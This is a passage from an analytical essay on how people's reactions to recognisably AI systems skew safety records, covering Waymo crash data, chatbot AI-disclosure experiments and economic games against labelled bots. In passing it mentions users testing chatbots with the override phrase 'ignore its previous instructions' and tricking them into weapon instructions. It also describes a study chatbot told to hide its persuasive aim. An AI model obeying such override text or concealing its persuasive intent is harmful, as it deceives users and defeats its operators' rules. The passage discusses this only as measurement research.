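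Waymo's record on single-vehicle crashes is strong evidence that its software is better than the average human driver at keeping a car on the road. It is weaker evidence about how well the software handles other people, because drunk, tired and speeding drivers cause many of these crashes and the software is never drunk or tired. A system could also avoid every fixed object and still depend on other drivers to let it merge.

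The pedestrian figure helps assess the prediction that people will step in front of cars they trust to stop. If the risk each time stayed the same, people would have to step out about 13 times as often before Waymo's pedestrian injury rate matched that of human drivers. The record omits near misses, so it does not show whether people have already started stepping out more often.

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction compared with human drivers. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Waymo's summary doesn't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit another vehicle from those in which another driver hit the Waymo. If the pattern in Teoh and colleagues' data still holds, another driver hit the Waymo in most of these crashes, and the driver behind is mainly responsible for stopping.

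Injury claims could also make Waymo's record on front-to-rear crashes look worse than it is. Waymo counts any injury that someone alleges, while its human benchmark starts with injuries in police reports and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. If people are more likely to claim a sore neck when they know that a large company owns the other car, recognition inflates Waymo's injury count. But airbag deployments don't depend on what people claim, and front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 41%, about as much as those with injuries. Inflated claims are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that front-to-rear crashes improved so little.

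Waymo's overall reduction of 82% depends partly on the allowance for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is about 1.47 times the number in police records (1 / 0.68). Without that allowance, the reduction would be about 74%.

Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars are empty. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injury. But empty cars can't account for most of Waymo's improvement in crash rates, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

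Insurance claims select crashes differently, because they generally require someone to hold Waymo responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites an earlier study that found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo in 25.3 million miles, 88% and 92% below the human rates. If recognizing a Waymo makes people more eager to claim against the company, the effect has not been large enough to cancel this advantage. The figures leave out most crashes in which someone rear-ends a Waymo, so they provide little evidence about how other drivers behave behind one.

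### Using struck cars in place of miles

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors publish little or none, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for them. Quasi-induced exposure compares drivers without knowing how far they drove. It assumes that drivers who run into the car ahead hit a roughly random sample of the cars on the road. A fleet that does 2% of the driving should then account for about 2% of the cars hit from behind. If it accounts for much less than 2% of the cars that run into the one ahead, it runs into others less often than average.

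In the crash study described above, Jang applied this method to driverless cars from every company that reports to NHTSA. The analysis covered rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved at least a suspected minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another driver struck them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1.0, because every two-car rear-end crash between them has one striking car and one struck car.

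The result does not depend on a single company or definition of a serious crash. It ranged from 0.077 to 0.150 across definitions. With Waymo excluded, it was 0.143, although so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

Jang had good reason to take each car's role from coded fields in the reports, such as the point of contact, rather than from the written descriptions. Companies write the descriptions, and the language model tended to reproduce the companies' framing. Of 26 crashes in which the coded fields showed the automated car as the striking one, the model classified only 7 that way. Teoh and colleagues used the written descriptions, though people may read them more carefully than the model did. If two of the 13 crashes they coded as a driver hitting a Waymo from behind were really the reverse, Waymos would have rear-ended others 82% less often than human drivers,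 not 91%.

### How reactions distort the ratio

Let a be how often a fleet runs into the car ahead per mile, and b how often other drivers run into it from behind. If the fleet drives m miles, the ratio is

(a × m) / (b × m) = a / b

The miles cancel out, which is why the method doesn't need them. For human drivers, the two rates are equal. Call that common rate h. Dividing the fleet's own striking rate by the human one gives

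a / h = (a / b) × (b / h)

The ratio a / b therefore gives the fleet's relative striking rate only if b / h is 1, meaning that other drivers hit the fleet's cars as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars. That may not be true if people react differently to cars they recognize as self-driving.

Suppose an automated fleet runs into the car ahead 0.12 times as often as human drivers do. If drivers behind it are cautious and hit it half as often as they would hit a human-driven car, the ratio of cars it hits to cars that hit it doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, and the fleet looks worse than it is. If they follow too closely, or the car's abrupt braking surprises them, and they hit it twice as often, the ratio falls to 0.06 and the fleet looks better than it is.

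Exploitation in front of the car can have the opposite effect. If drivers cut in closely and then brake, the automated car will run into them more often, which raises a and therefore the ratio, even if the software is no worse. But if the automated car brakes in time and the driver behind it does not, the same cut-in raises b and lowers the ratio. The driver who cut in may leave without touching either car.

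Jang recognized the problem with abrupt braking and looked for signs of it. In several types of crash at junctions or from the side, the automated car was much more likely than a human-driven one to be stationary at impact. In sideswipes between cars going the same way, for example, automated cars were stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% compared with 65%), and Jang concluded that the data showed no sign of the bias there.

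That check rules out little. A driver who follows too closely may hit a braking car before it stops, and the car would then count as moving. The lower share of stationary cars in rear-end crashes could even mean that more drivers hit automated cars that were slowing down.

Mileage allows a more direct test of whether struck cars are a fair stand-in for miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead at 0.09 times the human rate, and other drivers hit them from behind at 0.60 times the human rate. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives 0.15, which is within Jang's interval. But if struck cars were a fair stand-in, the 0.60 would be 1. On these numbers, the method is biased against Waymo, making its striking rate look about 1.7 times as high as it was. The confidence interval for the 0.60 just includes 1, so chance could also explain the discrepancy.

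Jang included every company but only the more serious crashes, while Teoh and colleagues included only Waymo and used the reasonable-person test. Both used federal reports from the same years, so their agreement shows that the two methods give similar answers but does not independently confirm their findings.

### Few rear-end crashes despite short gaps

If other drivers were exploiting Waymos on a large scale, both kinds of rear-end crash should become more common. Drivers who cut in and brake would give the Waymo less time to stop, and when it braked suddenly, the driver behind would have less time too. Both kinds were less common for Waymos than for human drivers, which is evidence against exploitation strong enough to outweigh the other factors that affect these crashes.

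The crash record does not rule out the possibility that other drivers exploit Waymo's cars and that Waymo's driving makes up for it. A relative rate of 0.09 for hitting the car ahead could mean that drivers cut in dangerously twice as often and each cut-in is 0.045 times as likely to cause a crash. It could also mean that they cut in half as often and each cut-in is 0.18 times as likely to cause one. The software would be four times as good at avoiding crashes in the first case as in the second, but the crash record would be the same.

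Crashes in which someone hits a Waymo from behind are a better test of whether other drivers are more cautious around Waymos, because a human has to stop in time whether or not the car ahead is a Waymo. If caution explained the whole 40% reduction in these crashes, it would be cutting them by a factor of about 1.7. But the studies of following distance described earlier did not consistently find that drivers stay further back from automated cars. The reduction could instead come from Waymos braking more smoothly or driving on slower roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes.

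Even if caution explains this entire reduction, the reduction is only a small part of Waymo's advantage. At the human rate, other drivers would have hit Waymos from behind about 22 times instead of 13. Waymo had 139 fewer crashes in total than expected at the human rate, and those nine make up about 6% of the difference.

A driver who trusts a Waymo to brake might turn left across its path when she would wait for a human driver. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' (0.23 to 0.46 times as large, depending on the definitions). This makes widespread exploitation of this kind less likely, but the category also includes crashes in which the driverless car was turning. If the software rarely makes bad turns, the share could be smaller even if other drivers take more chances.

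### New rules that leave out minor hits

Since June 16, 2025, NHTSA has required companies to report a crash with $1,000 or less in damage only if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies must still report crashes that are serious in another way, such as those causing an injury that needs hospital treatment. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, because these rarely help it find defects.

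Those incidents are some of the most useful for studying other drivers. If drivers become careless around familiar robotaxis, the first sign might be more light bumps from behind, which companies no longer have to report. An analyst who compared all reports from 2024 and 2026 would also see fewer crashes per mile and a higher ratio of striking to struck cars, even if nobody had changed how they drove. Jang's threshold for serious crashes largely avoids this problem but leaves fewer cases to study.

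NHTSA also declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses, saying it did not design the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. If companies reported minor hits and, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, monthly mileage for each location, researchers could track whether people run into automated cars more often as they get used to them.

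## Chatbots that disclose they are AI

A chatbot mostly does harm when users act on its bad advice, for example by taking the wrong dose of a medicine or giving up a treatment that works. Telling users that a chatbot is AI may make them less willing to act on its advice, which could improve its safety record even if the advice stays just as bad. The effect of this disclosure is easier to isolate in chatbots than in cars, because a company can add or remove one sentence and leave the rest of the software unchanged.

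### Sales calls with and without a disclosure

An early field experiment found a very large effect. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Some of the bots did not disclose what they were, some did so before the conversation began, and others did so later. The calls offered borrowers a loan renewal, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*

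Chatbots that did not disclose they were AI sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it, and bought less because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to prejudice against machines, since the same kind of bot had matched proficient workers when customers were not told it was AI.

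Disclosed calls were much shorter, but the result held when the researchers checked for customers who hung up as soon as they heard the disclosure and for those who never responded. This matters for a safety record because a customer who listens briefly and says no still leaves a conversation in the log. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call. It was also weaker among customers with previous experience of AI, so it may well have shrunk since 2019.

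Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when the caller was offering work. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) had a truck-sharing platform's voice bot call 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start lowered the chance of a response by about 11%. Giving the bot filler words and interjections raised that chance by 5.6%, and they still improved results when the bot also disclosed that it was AI. The way a bot talks can evidently offset some of the effect of disclosure.

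Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to an AI caller for the first few days. Its synthetic voice was easy to recognize. On the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within 10 seconds on the AI than on a human, but the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI. Those who did promise were also less likely to repay. Because the AI was also worse at conversation than the human callers, the experiment cannot separate the effect of recognizing an AI from the effect of how it handled the call. The result still suggests that an analyst who reads "I'll do that" in a chatbot's log should not assume that the user did it.

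### Harm per conversation or per piece of advice followed

Suppose a chatbot gives one piece of advice in each conversation, 2% of its advice is bad, and everyone who follows bad advice is harmed. Without a disclosure, one user in ten acts on the advice. A disclosure stops four fifths of those users from acting on it, about the same proportion as in the sales calls, but they still have the conversation.

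| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations with bad advice | 200 | 200 |
| Users who act on the advice | 1,000 | 200 |
| Users harmed | 20 | 4 |
| Harm per 10,000 conversations | 20 | 4 |
| Harm per 1,000 pieces of advice followed | 20 | 20 |

Harm per conversation falls by 80%, although the chatbot gives bad advice as often as before. Harm per piece of advice followed does not change. A regulator can use the first figure to see how much harm the service does now. The second is more useful to people who plan to rely on the chatbot or want to predict what will happen if users come to trust it.

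The result also depends on whether users put off by the disclosure still appear in the log. If the disclosure instead drove away four fifths of all users before they typed anything, 2,000 conversations and 4 harms would remain. The rate would still be 20 harms per 10,000 conversations, even though total harms had fallen just as far.

Dividing by messages or minutes adds another distortion, because disclosure changes how long people talk. Disclosure shortened the sales calls, but a different kind of notice, described below, made people write slightly more.

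A harm count also leaves out the benefits users lose because of the disclosure. Of the 800 users who no longer act on the advice, 784 would have acted on good advice, which some of them may have needed.

### Persuasion by language models

Several newer experiments with language models found that an AI label hardly changed how persuasive their messages were. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message carried a label naming an expert AI model as its author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

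In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot argued for a campaign's position in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. It shifted their views toward that position by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to AI, so the label added almost no information. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Reading these instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. This group wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the unlabeled group.

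Everyone in that experiment had to chat for at least two rounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot or leave, so their design misses any effect of a notice on who engages.

Two experiments on conspiracy theories used similar methods but reached different results. In one, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people debated one of their unfounded beliefs with a language model, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or an "expert". The label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 21% wrote comments suggesting that they suspected an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

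In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a conspiracy theory about the disease. The final sample of 554 people included a control group. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew their partner was AI and by about 13 when they thought it was human. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants judged the AI to be less neutral.

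That difference may be an overestimate, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was real, leaving about 180 in that group. If those 87 changed their minds only as much as the people who knew they were talking to AI, the label's effect would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4. If they didn't change their minds at all, the effect would be less than 2 points.

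This kind of resistance makes people less likely to believe a chatbot, whether it spreads false health claims or corrects them. A safety record that counts only harmful persuasion would reflect the benefit of this resistance but not the harm.

### How large is the effect now?

In a field experiment reported in *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng posted shampoo advertisements on the Chinese social network Weibo in 2023. Posts that named ChatGPT as the author drew 48.1% more responses than posts with the same text but no disclosure. Most of the increase came from people clicking to read more, probably out of curiosity, which may fade. The experiment tested posts rather than conversations, and only 46 posts carried the ChatGPT label because Weibo banned such labels several days into the experiment.

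The table gives the main results as percentage changes. If harm were proportional to the behavior in the second column, the last column would also be the change in harm per conversation, or per view for written messages.

| Experiment | What people did | AI label compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Bought the product | No disclosure | −80% |
| Xu and colleagues | Responded to the call | No disclosure | −11% |
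| He and colleagues | Responded to the post | No disclosure | +48% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Moved toward the policy | No label | +1% (−18% to +20%) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Moved toward the policy | No label | 0% (−16% to +17%) |
| Ballot and colleagues | Lost confidence in a conspiracy theory | Human label | −45% |

The ranges come from the studies' confidence intervals (95% for the first and 90% for the second). Both rule out a drop close to the size of the one in the sales calls, but a change of 15% in either direction remains possible, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between two chatbots.

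The effect of disclosure varies partly with what people would have believed without it. A notice can't change much when nearly everyone has already recognized the AI, but it could do more in customer service, where people are often unsure. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, 62.6% of 503 British adults said they had at some point been uncertain whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. People can also stay mistaken for days. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 participants exchanged messages for seven days with a human and a language model posing as a human, and came to trust the language model more than the human. Nearly all of those who had doubts decided that their partner was human.

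Prior belief cannot be the whole explanation, though. Only 31% of the people who read Gallegos and colleagues' unlabeled message thought AI had written it, so the label was new information to most readers, and it still made no difference. The consequences of agreeing may matter more, since people in a paid survey can agree with a message without acting on it, while the customers on the phone had to commit to a loan. If so, survey experiments will tend to underestimate how much a label changes harm from advice that is expensive or unpleasant to follow.

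### Whether people take the advice

For health advice, the label effect seems to be small. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 Americans advice to a fictional patient about chest pain and diet, and attributed it to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated whether the patient should take the advice from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). The averages were 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Whether the advice fitted common sense mattered more, with averages of 3.40 when it did and 3.12 when it didn't.

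This second difference was about the same whoever gave the advice. A chatbot whose mistakes sound sensible could therefore do more harm than one that makes as many strange ones, and labeling it as AI would do little to change that. People who were skeptical of doctors also tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, so if a service attracts such people, labeling its advice as AI might make them follow it more.

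People can rate one adviser above another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real money after talking it over with a chatbot, talking it over with another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Because neither source's advice had a detectable effect, the experiment can't show how much an AI label would change the effect of advice that does work. The chatbot also offered more facts than the humans did, so part of its better rating was a reaction to what it said.

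Raters in other studies mostly favor human sources. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled "expert" than when it had no label. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who rated simulated chats liked and trusted a chatbot less when it mentioned that it was AI.

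None of this measures whether people check a chatbot's advice before acting on it, which can reverse the bias. If users would have caught half of the bad advice from someone they thought was human, but don't check a computer's advice because they trust it to get facts right, labeling the chatbot as AI roughly doubles the harm per piece of advice followed. Even that rate therefore depends on how users react to the label as well as on the software.

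### Confiding in a machine and lying to it

How much a chatbot can help someone depends on what they tell it. Earlier studies often found that people who believed they were talking to a computer worried less about being judged and revealed more. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, did not find this effect. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Willingness to share private information averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot.

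The comparison between the chatbot and online doctor groups isolates the effect of the label, and the difference was not statistically significant. The labels also may not have worked well. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, people in the online doctor group averaged 5.12 on a 7-point scale, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) labeled answers from both real people and a language model as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants felt less close to a partner labeled as AI and wrote shorter replies to it, regardless of who had written the answers. However, in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined 146 studies in which an artificial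 agent and a human performed equally well, and found that people trusted agents and humans about equally and revealed about as much to each. But those studies go back to 2003, and many of the agents were far simpler than current chatbots.

If people do confide more in a chatbot, its record can look worse because it is helping more of them. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 users have suicidal thoughts. If the service used human counselors, 20 of the 50 would disclose this, and if it used a chatbot, 30 would. If each mishandles one such conversation in ten, the log would show 2 failures for the counselors and 3 for the chatbot. But the users who never raised the subject, 30 with the counselors and 20 with the chatbot, don't appear in either log. If people instead confide less in a chatbot, the bias is reversed, and the chatbot looks safe partly because users don't bring up difficult subjects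 with it.

Lying has a similar effect on a service that relies on what users say about their age, symptoms or reasons for asking. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were more likely to lie to a machine than to a human, whether or not the machine seemed humanlike. Zhou and colleagues found a small-to-medium reduction in moral behavior and feelings of guilt toward artificial agents, and a medium-to-large reduction in generosity and helpfulness. The borrowers who broke their promises to an AI caller fit this pattern. A chatbot that gives adult material to a child who lied about her age has failed, but a human agent might have faced such lies less often, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

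### Insults and attempts to break the chatbot

Little direct evidence exists on whether people insult or test a known chatbot more than they would a human agent. The Fox School of Business (2020), where Luo worked, reported that customers were willing to be "brash and rude" once they knew they were speaking to a robot, but did not report how often this happened. No published experiment appears to have presented the same agent as AI to some users and as human to others, then counted insults, attempts to make it break its rules, and harmful replies.

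For *RealityTest*, 784 people in 49 countries wrote or recorded what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. About 31% asked directly, and only 3.2% tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems, for example by telling the AI to ignore its previous instructions. A disclosure should make these tests unnecessary, so it might reduce the number of messages that look like attacks. But it would not deter someone who wants to make the chatbot do something forbidden, and that person would learn from it which tricks to try.

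A small change in the share of hostile conversations could distort a chatbot's measured rate of harmful replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations and 1 of every 100 hostile ones. If 1% of conversations are hostile, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2 per 10,000. If disclosure raises the hostile share to 3%, the rate doubles to about 4 per 10,000.

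Avoidance can also raise the rate, as it did when careful drivers kept away from the driverless car in the first section. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are hostile. If half of the ordinary users leave because of the disclosure and all of the hostile ones stay, 5,050 conversations remain, including the same 100 hostile ones. Harmful replies per conversation rise by about half, while the total number of harmful replies falls by a quarter. A company comparing its logs from before and after the disclosure could wrongly conclude that an update had made its model worse.

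Counts of harmful replies in conversation logs also combine very different events. A user who spends an hour coaxing an insult out of a chatbot for fun has probably suffered no harm, while the same insult could hurt someone who came for help. A user who tricks the chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon may endanger people who never used it. Counting harmful replies separately by what the user wanted would keep a rise in pranks from looking like a rise in danger. A human agent's harmful replies need to be sorted the same way before anyone compares the two, especially if the human can end an abusive call and the chatbot has to keep answering.

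## Games played against known and disguised bots

Chat logs and traffic recordings rarely show why someone treated an AI badly. Simple games played for money make the reason clearer, because researchers can isolate the label's effect by running the same program for every player and changing only whether players think it is a person. The sales calls described earlier used the same idea, but a game also shows exactly what each choice costs the other side.

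### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the points that Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used in *Algorithm exploitation*, with the participant's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 70 / 70 | 0 / 100 |
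| Participant defects | 100 / 0 | 30 / 30 |

A player earns 30 more points by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 30 points instead of the 70 they would have received if both had cooperated.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they can pass each other safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and force the other car to brake, but if both drivers try this, both have to stop. They lose only some time, whereas two defectors in the crosswalk game described earlier collide. Fear therefore plays a smaller part in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes it easier to see whether people are willing to take advantage of a partner.

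### Fifty rounds with a real or supposed bot

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separately varied whether a player's partner was human and whether the player thought so. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds with one partner, either another person or S++, a program that learns during the game which strategies work well. They told about half the players in each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

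Players cooperated 46% of the time with the S++ bot and 41% of the time with a human, averaged across those who thought their partner was a bot and those who thought it was human. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes long runs of defection, which kept cooperation with it steady while cooperation between humans declined. But players who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less often. The bot did better than a human when players thought it was human, but worse when they knew it was a bot.

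By the end of the game, the labeled bot did as well as partners whom players knew to be human, but only because cooperation between humans had declined so far. An evaluator would have ranked the bot below a human based on the early rounds, but equal to one based on the last few.

In the first round, labeling the partner a bot or a human made too little difference to cooperation to distinguish from chance. In the second and third rounds, players were less willing to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. In the second round, believing the partner was human increased cooperation about half as much as seeing the partner cooperate in the first round did.

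The later rounds are harder to interpret because S++ adapts to the other player. It has a target payoff, which starts at the level of mutual cooperation and drops when the other player defects. As the target drops, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target dropped further when players knew that S++ was a bot, so part of the 10-point gap may come from players reacting to a bot that their own defections had made less cooperative. The same could happen with any AI that learns from its users, and removing the label might not reverse the effect quickly.

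Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These players behaved much like those who were not given this advice. The advice was probably sound, since players who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more.

### Distrust or exploitation?

People might defect against an AI because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of it. On the road, the first belief would make people cautious around the AI and the second would lead them to exploit it, with opposite effects on its safety record. Karpus and colleagues distinguished these motives by asking players what they expected.

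Their players, recruited online in the United States, each played one game against an anonymous person or an AI. The researchers described the AI as being developed to reason much like a human, and it cooperated as often as human players had. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% of players expected a human partner to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. But 49% cooperated with a human and only 36% with the AI. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI.

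With about 100 players in each group, the 13-point difference is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 27 points.

The trust game gave a clearer result. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player, knowing that the first has cooperated, can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Of the second players, 75% cooperated when the first player was a human and 34% when it was an AI. First players, who had no chance to exploit anyone, cooperated about as often with an AI (78%) as with a human (74%).

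Players might also have defected because they wanted to beat a machine. Karpus and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player who defects against a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing but earns 50 points instead of 100. The cooperation rate was 86% with humans and 80% with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Players seemed to care more about the extra money than about beating the machine.

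In another game, one player could take a risk purely to benefit the other, who then chose whether to return the favor. Of the 49 people who received the favor from a human, 43% returned it, compared with 22% of the 51 who received it from an AI. Those who exploited an AI reported feeling much less guilty than those who exploited a human.

### What the label costs a bot

The figures from the prisoner's dilemma show how this reaction would affect a bot's score. Suppose a bot cooperates 49% of the time, as human players did, and never adapts. It averages 0.49 × 70 + 0.51 × 100 = 85.3 points when the other player cooperates and 0.49 × 0 + 0.51 × 30 = 15.3 points when the other player defects.

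| What players believe | Share who cooperate | Bot's average score | Games in which a player exploits the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is human | 49% | 0.49 × 85.3 + 0.51 × 15.3 = 49.6 | 0.49 × 0.51 = 25% |
| Partner is AI | 36% | 0.36 × 85.3 + 0.64 × 15.3 = 40.5 | 0.49 × 0.64 = 31% |

The label lowers the bot's score by 18%, although the bot plays exactly as people do. An evaluator who saw only the labeled score would underestimate the bot's unlabeled score by 9.1 points. Players also exploit the bot in about a quarter more games when it is labeled. If harm occurred only in games where players exploited the bot, and was equally likely in each of them, the label would also raise the bot's harm rate by about a quarter.

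With these payoffs, the bot scores 70 points more when another player cooperates, whether the bot itself cooperates or defects. The label therefore lowers the bot's score by 0.13 × 70 = 9.1 points however often it cooperates, provided that players react to the label the same way whatever the bot does.

The score is a poor guide to how well a bot treats people, though. A labeled bot that always defected would average 55.2 points, more than the human-like bot earns even when unlabeled.

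### The same games in Japan

Karpus and colleagues later had 600 people in Japan play the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games. The table shows how many cooperated.

| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
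| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

In the Japanese version of the prisoner's dilemma, the label would change a bot's score by less than 1 point. Guilt about exploiting a partner also differed between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a human. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human. Guilt may restrain Japanese players from exploiting AI, but the study shows only that guilt and restraint occurred together.

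These results leave open the possibility that people in Japan sometimes exploit AI. When Karpus and colleagues combined the cases from both games that best reveal exploitation, 69% of Japanese players cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. If a difference of that size is real, their study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. There is better evidence that people exploit AI less in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the trust game.

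The Americans also played before the Japanese, whose games took place in 2021, so timing could explain some of the difference between the countries. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of their games during the COVID-19 pandemic, more players cooperated with the AI in one of them. But players still exploited the AI when the researchers repeated the trust game, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

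Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis may catch on in Tokyo before New York, if people behave on the road as they do in these games. For the same reason, a company that expanded from New York to Tokyo could see its safety record improve without changing its software.

How a machine acts may matter more than its label. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* also studied Americans and Japanese. When the partner was from the other culture, people cooperated 41% of the time with humans and 34% with machines. The emotions the partner displayed made a larger difference. People cooperated 45% of the time when the partner showed cooperative emotions and 29% when it showed competitive ones.

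### Language models as partners

Most of these results predate chatbots that can hold a conversation. More recent experiments with language models have found exploitation in some conditions but not others.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played single games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. Players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 49% of the time when ChatGPT was deciding and 56% when the person was. They rated AI as less cooperative and trustworthy than humans, so some may have defected out of distrust, although ChatGPT always cooperated in this game.

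Many players made separate choices for a human partner and for ChatGPT, and making both may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. When players knew only that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, they behaved as they did toward a human. If that holds elsewhere, a system that people only suspect is AI may have a record similar to an unlabeled system's.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) varied how the AI behaved. They had 1,152 people, mostly Chinese university students, play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some played with other people and the rest with versions of GPT-4. One version tried to help its partner and nearly always cooperated. A "fair" version weighed both sides' interests, slightly favored its own, and occasionally broke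 a promise to cooperate.

When players knew their partner was AI, they cooperated with the fair version about as often as other players did with humans. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the helpful version. The main results were the same when the researchers said only that the partner could be a machine or a human. This suggests that players were reacting mostly to the helpful version's conduct. People may take advantage of a partner that always gives way, whatever they think it is, as some drivers did with the always-yielding cars in the virtual-reality study described earlier.

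The label may still have had some effect. Players who had agreed to cooperate broke their promises more often with every version of the AI than with humans, even though they rated the fair version as more trustworthy than human partners.

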